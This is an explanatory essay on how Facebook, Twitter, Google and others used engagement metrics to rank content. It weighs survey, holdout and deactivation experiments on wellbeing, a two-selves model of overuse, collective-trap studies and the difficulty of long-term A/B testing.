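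Facebook also compared users with a holdout that kept the older ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new ranking raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. Another survey compared wellbeing with a six-month holdout, covering 100,000 people in all, and found no difference. If half of them were in each group, the margin of error would have been about

1.96 × √(1/50,000 + 1/50,000) ≈ 0.012 standard deviations

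which leaves room for only a very small average effect on the people surveyed. A change that Facebook had justified by its benefits for wellbeing had produced none that a large survey could detect after six months. It hadn't produced a detectable average harm either.

The complaints about quality and the small gain in satisfaction may both be accurate. People who compared their feed in summer 2018 with the previous year's were reacting to everything that had changed, including what others chose to post. A comparison with a holdout misses changes in what gets posted, because both groups see posts from the same publishers. The new ranking could have sorted the posts available in 2018 slightly better than the old one, while also leading publishers to post worse material.

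### How publishers and parties responded

Publishers and politicians told Facebook that this was happening. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on animals and self-care were struggling to reach people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

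Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Breitbart, a highly partisan site, lost 46% of its traffic while ABC News lost 12%, which doesn't fit a simple story in which divisive publishers won.

Political parties made similar complaints. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team said the new ranking had led it to shift its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook heard comparable accounts from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own estimates, and politicians who have become more negative have a reason to blame Facebook. But a party gains little by admitting that it attacks its opponents more than it used to, and the complaints came from several countries.

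Outside researchers have found patterns that fit these accounts, but they can't establish the cause. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) studied how Americans engaged with 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020 and found two shifts, which it links to major News Feed updates. In each shift, liberals and conservatives moved further apart in the news they engaged with, and the average quality of that news fell. Total engagement rose in the first shift and fell in the second, so lower quality did not always come with more activity. The study has no comparison group, and much else was changing in American politics in those years.

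Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed. They conclude that the 2018 change greatly increased the political share of these posts by reducing the amount of non-political content. Their data cover what the pages and groups published, but not what Facebook showed in people's feeds.

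Facebook rejected the broader accusation. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and argued that the company turned down some of its researchers' ideas because the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. In that post, he didn't dispute the point values, the user surveys or the parties' complaints.

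Zuckerberg defended the change by saying Facebook had made it knowing that people would spend less time on the site. ABC News (2021) quotes him asking whether a company focused on profits over people would do that. He also said that advertisers don't want to appear next to angry content. He was right about time spent, but Facebook's larger worry in 2017 was that people would stop posting and eventually leave, and the change helped the business by reducing that risk.

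### Removing the rewards for anger

Since 2017, Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reports that one employee warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to click the angry face to show that they disliked something, but Facebook counted those clicks as a reason to show similar posts more often.

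However, angry reactions were a small share of the total. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. If both had equal weight, love reactions would have contributed about 26 times as many points as angry ones, so the bonus for reactions mostly promoted posts that people loved. The harm was concentrated in areas such as low-quality political news and health misinformation, where angry reactions were much more common.

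Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes in 2018, and to that of one and a half likes in 2020. In September 2020 it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity didn't fall. Managers had rejected similar proposals in 2019, partly because they were reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another. It looks like Facebook could have improved the feed earlier without reducing engagement.

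Comments were harder to deal with. Without the points for angry reactions, the attack on teachers in the example drops from 1.94 to 1.64 but still ranks above the puppy post. In early tests, reducing the role of downstream MSI for political and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

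This condition made the metric very hard to correct. Replacing the attack on teachers with the puppy lowers the expected score by 0.84 points each time, even if the user is happier with the puppy. A fix that removed arguments would therefore tend to lower MSI, which would have given Zuckerberg grounds to reject it. Facebook used MSI to rank posts, set staff goals and decide which changes to ship, so the metric's faults affected all three.

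In August 2021, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced in *Political Content in Feeds*, a company post with dated updates, that Facebook was expanding tests that changed how it ranked political posts. The tests gave less weight to predicted comments and shares, and more to the chance that a user would respond negatively. In a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook went further and said it would "take away all weight" that comment and share predictions had added. Under such a rule, with the angry reaction already weighted at zero, the post about teachers would keep only the 0.04 points it earns from likes.

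In May 2022 the company reported that people in the tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable, and in July it applied the change worldwide. Removing a misleading signal had reduced the amount of politics in the feed, but it had not helped Facebook recognise good political posts. Social Media Today, summarising a later Wall Street Journal report, says high-quality news publishers lost more views than less trustworthy ones and complaints about misinformation rose. Donations through Facebook's fundraising tool also fell in the first half of 2022.

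In April 2023 the company, by then called Meta, said it was giving more weight to surveys about whether political posts were informative, meaningful or worth people's time. It announced another approach in January 2025 but didn't say in its post whether it was bringing back the old weights on comments and shares.

### The "bad for the world" experiments

Facebook had already tried using surveys to demote harmful posts in a 2020 series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes these experiments from an internal summary.

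The company first asked users whether particular posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad, and Cunningham and colleagues add that this pattern was clearest among the 1–2% of posts with the widest reach. The engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed.

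The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", which prompted the team to try something else. The second version demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable material in people's feeds than the first but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

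Demoting more posts can leave more bad ones in the feed if each is demoted less. As an invented example, suppose that out of every 1,000 posts people see, users would call 120 bad for the world, and 50 of those are especially bad. Cutting views of the worst 50 by 80% removes 40 and leaves 80 bad posts. Cutting views of all 120 by 20% removes only 24 and leaves 96.

Facebook used its survey to choose which posts to demote, but it decided how strongly to demote them based on the effect on sessions. The version it shipped was probably still better than no demotion. MSI had failed because it was a poor measure of wellbeing. This time Facebook's engineers thought the measure was working, but the company settled for a weaker version because the stronger one reduced retention.

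Whether that was a mistake depends on why people came back less often. Sessions per user helped Bing recognise a broken search engine, so a company has good reason to worry when it falls. But users were judging a post's effect on the world rather than on themselves. Someone can enjoy a savage post about a politician and still think the world would be better without it. The fall in sessions could therefore mean that demoting such posts took away something users liked in order to protect other people. It could also mean that people checked Facebook less because there was less to get worked up about, and were no worse off for it.

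Roose and colleagues do not say how large the fall was or how long the test ran, so it is unclear whether the fall would have lasted. In another Facebook experiment, which removed some quality controls from the ranking, the effect on activity reversed between the first month and the second year.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the reporters that no News Feed change "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that their sources had no decision-making authority. His statement is compatible with their account, which is about sessions and doesn't claim that they were the only consideration. Senators later asked the company whether it judged teams by sessions and similar measures. Meta (2023) neither confirmed nor denied this in its written answers. It said that its evaluation of employees "does not turn on any single goal or metric", and that engagement was one of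 several goals, alongside safety, security and the prevalence of objectionable content. Even if sessions were one measure among many, they could still stop a change from shipping, as they did with the stronger demotion.

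## Why would people use a product more and benefit less?

An economist who saw people open Facebook less often after it demoted harmful posts more strongly would usually conclude that they had lost something they liked. The principle of revealed preference holds that people's choices show what they want, so someone who watches another video must expect more from it than from anything else she could be doing. If that is right, longer sessions mean happier users, and a company can safely judge its product by engagement.

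### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, but she was hoping he would move it out of reach. If she had eaten a bowl of salad instead, he would probably have been right to think she wanted more.

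In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user looks at items one after another, and two "selves" share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", the item appeals to this self and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The reflective self wants a limited amount. After each item it still wants more with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But it can close the app only when the current item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

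An item the user still wants is worth v on average. Every item, wanted or not, takes time she could have spent on something else, and that time is worth W.

A session then has two stretches. In the first, the reflective self still wants more. It has a 1 − q chance of being satisfied after each item, so this stretch lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the user has had enough but carries on anyway. The chance of at least one extra item is p, of at least two p², and so on, and these add up to p/(1 − p). Together:

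expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = v/(1 − q) − W × expected items

The second formula subtracts the value of all the time spent from the value of the wanted items. Suppose q is 0.9, v is 2 and W is 1. The user then wants 10 items on average, which are worth 20 to her in total.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
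| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 29, if she opened the app | −9 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the session by 73% and removes eight ninths of the benefit. She breaks even at p = 10/11, or about 0.91, where she spends 20 items' worth of time and gets exactly that much value back. Above that, she would be better off not opening the app at all.

In the model, the user's reflective self decides whether to open the app, and it correctly foresees how long she will be stuck there. She keeps coming back while the net benefit is above zero, and her sessions grow longer as p rises. They are longest at the break-even point, where she gets no net benefit, and just past it she stops using the app. A company that made its content steadily more moreish would therefore see engagement climb until one of its heaviest users suddenly quit.

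Real users differ in how much their time is worth, so only some would leave, and those who stayed would watch for longer. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern because it distinguishes moreish content from content that people value. Bing chose to measure sessions per user rather than queries for similar reasons.

The company in the model wants only to make its users better off, but it can see how long they stay and not how much they benefit. If people had no impulsive self, p would be zero and only lasting interest could keep them there, so the company would be right to maximise engagement. The company's mistake is to assume that real people are like this. Goodrow states this assumption plainly in his claim that YouTube viewers are happier "by definition" when they watch for longer.

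### When engagement is a good guide

The model allows only two reasons why the content with the highest engagement might not be the best for the user. It may be more moreish, or it may hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second reason doesn't involve any loss of self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Goodrow's ten-minute bow-tie lesson has the same problem.

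Where neither problem can be large, engagement works well. Suppose no item on a platform has a moreishness above 0.1, and every wanted item is worth about 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much the user can lose if the company picks content by engagement. With these numbers it is about

0.1 × 2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.22

compared with a net benefit of 10 in the first row of the table.

Moreish content can also be better content, as with a gripping drama series. Suppose a wanted item is worth 2 + p instead of 2, and the other numbers stay the same. As p rises from 0 to 0.68, the average session grows from 10 items to about 12, and the net benefit rises from 10 to 14.7. In this range, an experimenter with a good measure of benefit would find that it rises with engagement. Beyond it, engagement keeps rising but the net benefit falls, and the user quits at about p = 0.95, when her sessions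 are nearly 30 items long. So a company may correctly find in its early years that engagement is a good guide to benefit, but be wrong to rely on it later.

A company could look for signs of which side of the peak it is on. One is how people react to a suggested break. Someone who still wants more will ignore it, but someone who is only there on impulse gets a chance to leave, so if many users leave, the content is probably moreish. Surveys after a session also help, but finding that people are happier after long sessions wouldn't show that the company should make sessions longer. With p at 0.5 in the table, the user's longer sessions tend to be her better ones, because they are usually the ones in which her interest lasted, but raising p to 0.8 would still cut her average benefit from 9 to 6.

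Users can also try to correct the algorithm by refusing tempting items, giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. In an extension of the model, *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows that this is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. If users can show that they aren't interested with a little effort, such as an extra click, correcting the algorithm becomes worthwhile for less patient people too.

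### How much use would people rather avoid?

The model depends on people doing things they would not have chosen in advance. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much of this happens on phones. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and users usually could not override a limit on the spot.

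Of the people who had the tool, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the end of the study. Someone who always did what she planned would have no need for such limits. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

A separate random group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less a day for the first three weeks and 12 minutes less a day for the next three. Using the apps less had made it easier to keep doing so. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out such habits, because earlier sessions in their model don't affect later ones.

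Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combine the two results to estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This is more than twice the 22-minute effect of the limits because it includes the habits that people build up through overuse. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price, whereas the effect of the limits was measured directly. Both figures come from volunteers in 2020, early in the pandemic. The surveys had walked participants through setting limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted, and the researchers think the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

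The effect of self-control problems varied widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary, reports that these problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how long they spent on their phones.

People can overuse a product this much and still get a large net benefit from it. If 31% of the items in the table's example were unwanted, the session would be about 14.5 items long and the user would still be 5.5 ahead. The comparison is loose because the two models define overuse differently, but the dollar figures in the 2026 summary also suggest a large net benefit. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They compare this with estimates that a single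 platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year.

### What happens when people stop?

A user who foresees her own behaviour, as in the two-selves model, opens an app only if she expects to gain from it. Taking it away should therefore make her worse off. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested this on Facebook users before the American midterm elections of 2018. They asked 2,743 users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. From the 61% who named less than $102, they paid a random group to deactivate and used the rest as a comparison group. More than 90% of those paid to stay away did so.

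Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People reported spending more time offline, both watching television alone and seeing friends and family. An index of wellbeing, which covered happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations. That is small, though the researchers note that it is 25–40% of the typical effect of psychological treatments such as group training and individual therapy. About 80% of those who deactivated agreed that it had been good for them. Several weeks after the experiment, the deactivation group was still using Facebook's mobile app 11 minutes (22%) less per day than the comparison group.

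One explanation for these results is that people misjudge their own behaviour. In the phone experiment, people without either treatment underestimated their use over the following three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even after being reminded of their recent use. They could also predict that cutting back would have lasting effects, but they largely ignored this when deciding how much to use the apps. Sometimes people use a platform without deliberately deciding to open it, because a friend has sent them a video that plays inside another app.

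The wellbeing index may also leave out things people care about. People who left Facebook knew less about current events (by 0.19 standard deviations) and spent 15% less time on news. Their political views also became less polarised. Someone might accept being slightly more anxious to know what is going on.

The researchers found little evidence that Facebook was better for people who commented and posted than for those who only scrolled. Facebook had justified its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with research suggesting that it was better for people who commented and posted. The lack of a clear difference may help explain why Facebook's own survey found no gain in wellbeing.

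A much larger experiment before the 2020 election gave similar but smaller results. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, working with Meta, which could not block publication. The researchers paid a random 27% to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for one week. Because both groups deactivated, people were less likely to report feeling better simply because they had guessed what the experiment was about.

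An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The gains seemed to come mainly from people over 35 on Facebook and women under 25 on Instagram, but the researchers had not planned those comparisons in advance.

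This time the researchers could also see which apps people used instead. Participants spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps on their phones. This matters for interpreting the small effects, because W in the model is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. If she would be scrolling through another feed, she can't gain much by leaving Instagram. The experiment is therefore better evidence about Instagram compared with its substitutes than about time on a phone compared with time off it.

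Smaller trials could easily miss effects of this size. A meta-analysis, *The effects of social media restriction* (2025), brought together 32 articles with 5,544 participants, or about 173 each. With half in each group, the margin of error in a trial of that size would be roughly

1.96 × √(1/87 + 1/87) ≈ 0.30 standard deviations

which is five times the Facebook effect. It is unsurprising that another review, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), describes the earlier studies as inconsistent.

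### Does engagement ranking pick what people want?

Deactivation removes a whole platform, so it can't show whether the ranking is at fault. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied the ranking directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, answering questions such as whether they wanted to see more like each one.

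The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents, and made readers feel worse about the other side. But readers reported more happiness as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety.

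Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets than when they saw the most recent ones. People also said they slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but not its political tweets. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict this difference if political tweets, like potato chips, appeal more to impulse than the rest of the feed does. Other explanations also fit. For example, someone might reply to an infuriating tweet after careful thought, because she believes it needs an answer, and still not want to see another.

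Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. This list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preferences would therefore have given people a calmer feed, but possibly a more one-sided one. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better, for example by finding civil posts from political opponents.

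The audit covers only ten tweets at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. It measured only how people felt just after reading a tweet, and Milli and colleagues note that longer experiments with changed feeds have not found lasting effects on attitudes.

### Products that users wish did not exist

All these explanations involve a conflict within one person or between a person and an algorithm. People can also trap one another through their choices, even if each of them has perfect self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

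The researchers first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked the same question, but told users to assume that all other participants at their university would also be asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have every participant at the university deactivate, themselves included. Students were told that this campus-wide deactivation would go ahead if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the university, and those in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%.

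| Average value to current users over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Having access while others have it | $55 | $47 |
| Having access when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| The platform existing on campus at all | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that the average user would pay to have everyone leave. Users disagreed, though, with 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users putting a negative value on the platform's existence.

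The first and third rows differ because they compare using the platform with different alternatives. In the first, the alternative is to be without TikTok among people who have it. In the third, it is a campus without TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues express the relationship as

value of access = value of the platform existing − value of being a non-user

For TikTok, 55 = −24 − (−79), so the average user implicitly puts the cost of being left out at $79. For Instagram, it is $53. Staying is sensible for these users because leaving alone would make them even worse off.

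*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary, gives more evidence that people use these platforms to avoid being left out. Among users who wished that they and their network were off the platform, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Most non-users would also pay something to have everyone deactivate. The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, where there is little to miss out on, and students put a large positive value on the apps' existence.

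An ordinary A/B test cannot detect this kind of trap. Both groups share the platform with the same other users, so the test measures what a feature does for a person whose friends are still there. A feature that made absence more noticeable would raise both engagement and retention. In the two-selves model, people who get too little from an app eventually stop coming back, so a company that counts return visits might notice the problem. In this trap, people come back because staying away has become worse, and a daily time limit wouldn't help them much.

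These students are not typical of all users, and the negative average for Instagram is small. The third question also asked about only one campus, although many of a student's contacts are elsewhere. A related experiment supports the general point that people's choices depend on who else leaves. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a US ban removed everyone from TikTok at once than if they alone deactivated their TikTok accounts.

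### Which measure should count?

Defenders of revealed preference can point to how much money people want to give up social media. Participants in the 2018 Facebook experiment wanted a median of $100 and a mean of $180 to give up Facebook for four weeks. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of nearly 20,000 American users, who valued platforms at an average of between $78 a month for X and $101 for Facebook. It estimates that each of the four platforms studied gives Americans between $53 billion and $215 billion of value a year. People who spent more time on a platform also valued it more, which is evidence that engagement reflects something users care about.

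An improvement of 0.06 or 0.09 standard deviations in mood looks minor next to these amounts. The two kinds of evidence also come from partly different people. The deactivation experiments left out anyone who asked for a high payment, so they can't show whether the 39% who wanted at least $102 to leave Facebook would have felt better without it.

Money valuations have their own weaknesses. Allcott and colleagues note in the Facebook study that, according to earlier research, people don't hold such values firmly and experimenters can easily shift them. A high price may also reflect an impulsive attachment to the app. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that the price also includes what people would pay to avoid being left out, a harm the platform itself creates. Under the usual method, which holds other people's use constant, students valued TikTok at $55, yet they would on average have paid $24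 to be rid of it.

Survey answers are no more decisive. Saying that you spend too much time on your phone is respectable, and some people may say it without wanting to change. The answers also depend on the question. Only 33% of TikTok users told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60% had put a negative money value on its existence. The difference was reversed for Instagram, where 57% preferred a world without it and 46% gave it a negative value.

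Still, many people's regret is sincere. In the phone experiment, those who said they wanted to cut down were more likely to want limits, and the limits helped them more. Setting a limit is a choice too, so a person who blocks Instagram on Monday and wishes on Tuesday that she hadn't has revealed two conflicting preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues favor the one she had when planning ahead. That seems right for someone who loses sleep every night, but people can also misjudge what is good for them when they plan, for instance by undervaluing an evening of silly videos after a hard week.

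People who have both used a product and gone without it may be best placed to judge its value. After four weeks away from Facebook, participants in the 2018 experiment lowered the price they wanted for another four weeks away by up to 14%. Most said the break had been good for them, but they still wanted to be paid to stay off, perhaps because their friends were still on Facebook.

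## How long must a test run, and on how many users, before the gap shows?

The participants who left Facebook in 2018 stayed off it for four weeks. Product teams usually decide faster. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, draw on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and report that a typical test lasts from three days to three months. A social network may need less than a week, while a travel site needs longer because people rarely book trips. Large platforms run at least 10,000 tests a year. In the workshop's standard problem, a team has seven days of data on clicks, likes and visits, and wants to predict how a new ranking will change the number of daily users six months later.

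A short test can miss an effect because the effect is too small to stand out from the ordinary differences between people, or because it hasn't happened yet. Adding users helps only with the first problem.

### How often does the sign change?

Most effects keep their sign as a test runs longer. Researchers at Netflix looked back at 200 tests and found that in 95% of them, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. At Pinterest, a feature called badging raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, and the effect later shrank to 2.5%. The workshop participants thought published accounts exaggerate how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

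Although two months is long for a test, it is a short time over which to study a habit. Long tests are also unrepresentative, because teams stop tests that are going badly and keep long holdouts mainly for their biggest changes. Sigerson and colleagues concede that systematic public evidence is scarce.

The known reversals cluster in a few areas, including aggressive charging in games, some pricing tests, and changes to the quality or relevance of what people see. In one test of the last kind, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant to them. According to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team, these users spent less time on Facebook at first but more than the comparison group after a year. A likely explanation is that irrelevant notifications get some people to open the app that day, but over time those people learn to ignore notifications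 or switch them off.

Instagram also sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement, after it began using a model that estimates how much difference a notification makes (Meta, 2022). A system that picks notifications by the chance of a click will favour people who would have opened the app anyway.

In another experiment, Facebook instead lowered quality by giving a random group of users a ranking function with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that push down material such as clickbait. After one month these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues report that removing the terms for clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the biggest impact.

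Two opposing effects that act at different speeds could produce this pattern. Suppose clickbait immediately raises activity by 0.5% but also slowly drives people away, which eventually lowers activity by 1%, with half of that loss in the first six months. These numbers are invented, and only the combined effect at one month resembles Facebook's figure.

| Time since the change | Immediate gain | Slow loss | Net change in activity |
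|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +0.50% | −0.05% | +0.45% |
| 1 month | +0.50% | −0.11% | +0.39% |
| 6 months | +0.50% | −0.50% | 0 |
| 2 years | +0.50% | −0.94% | −0.44% |

A two-week test on a billion people would measure the +0.45% very precisely, but the team would still ship the wrong version. When YouTube demoted tabloid videos, watch time was lower for weeks and then recovered, which suggests that the delay can also be much shorter than two years.

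Long holdouts are also hard to interpret because a company changes its product a great deal in two years, so the test often compares two changing versions of the product instead of testing one fixed change. The Facebook result is good evidence that weak quality controls eventually reduce activity, but a poor guide to when the effect changed sign.

### How Google measured learning

Google's search advertising team had a similar problem. Showing more ads brings in more clicks at first, but people who keep clicking on bad ads learn to ignore ads. The team called this "ads blindness" and used "ads sightedness" for the opposite, when good ads make people more willing to click. Running an ordinary test for longer did not isolate the learned effect, because the immediate effect was much larger and varied with the seasons and with other changes to the system.

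*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. One, which Google calls a post-period, is to end the test by giving both groups the same version again. If people who spent three months with more ads now click less than the others on identical pages, the earlier exposure must be the reason.

A post-period gives the team no results until the test is over. So Google also picked a fresh random set of users each day, from people who normally saw the old version, and showed them the new one for that day only. These users saw the new ads before their habits had time to change. Comparing them with people who had seen the new version all along shows how habits change while the test is still running. In this example with invented numbers, the new version shows more ads.

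| Version for the past 60 days | Version today | Ad clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10 |
| Old | New | 13 |
| New | New | 12 |

The immediate effect is 13 − 10 = 3 extra clicks, and the learned effect is 12 − 13 = −1. An ordinary test would show only the sum, a gain of 2. If the learned effect later reached −4, the new version would get fewer clicks than the old one.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that, across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, fast at first and then more slowly. The studies usually took about three months each. The paper attributes the changes in willingness to click to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, judged by the ads' relevance and the pages they led to. The team then built a model that predicts these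 changes from measures available in a short test.

Google acted on this by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked for Google, say this was good for both users and the business. They had reason to describe the result favourably, but Google probably wouldn't have cut so many ads based on a finding it didn't believe.

Three months isn't always enough. The music service Pandora varied its advertising in a test lasting 21 months, and some effects after a year were more than double those at two months. For ranking changes on social media, participants in the 2026 workshop put the half-life of the effect on daily users at around one month, meaning that half of the long-run effect has appeared by then. If the rest follows an exponential curve, as Google's ad learning did,

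share of the final effect = 1 − 2^(−days/30)

which gives 15% after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. A change that will eventually raise daily users by 1% would show a rise of about 0.28% on day 14. Subscription services have to wait for a date as well, because a customer who has lost interest may not cancel until the monthly renewal comes round.

### What happened when platforms removed the algorithm?

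Switching off ranking is one of the largest changes a platform can make to a feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2018 Facebook test of a mostly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes what may be the same test, which began in February 2018 and covered 0.05% of users. People hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many from public pages they didn't follow. They also spent longer scrolling through the feed and saw more ads, so Facebook earned more money from it. That fits the 3% fall if they spent less time on everything else. A team that judged the test by advertising revenue would have mistaken a worse product for an improvement, as with Bing's broken search results.

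*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest public experiment, run with Meta around the 2020 American election. The experiment moved a random group of volunteers to chronological feeds. Over three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The 3% at ten days and the 20% at three months should not be read as points on one curve, because the two Facebook tests used different feeds and different people. The volunteers were also heavy users. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) notes that the comparison group in a companion experiment spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American monthly user.

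The chronological feeds contained more political content, more untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. But the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on issues or in how much they disliked the other side. Another experiment in the project reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

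Feeds may matter little for such attitudes, or three months may have been too short to change them. In *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* (Savchuk, 2023), Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, says that attitudes are "very slow to change". He also points out that people who leave a less engaging feed find something else to do, and in this experiment many went to TikTok, YouTube and Reddit. The volunteers' friends still had ranked feeds, so the test missed any effect of ranking on what people post, a limit that Milli and colleagues also raise.

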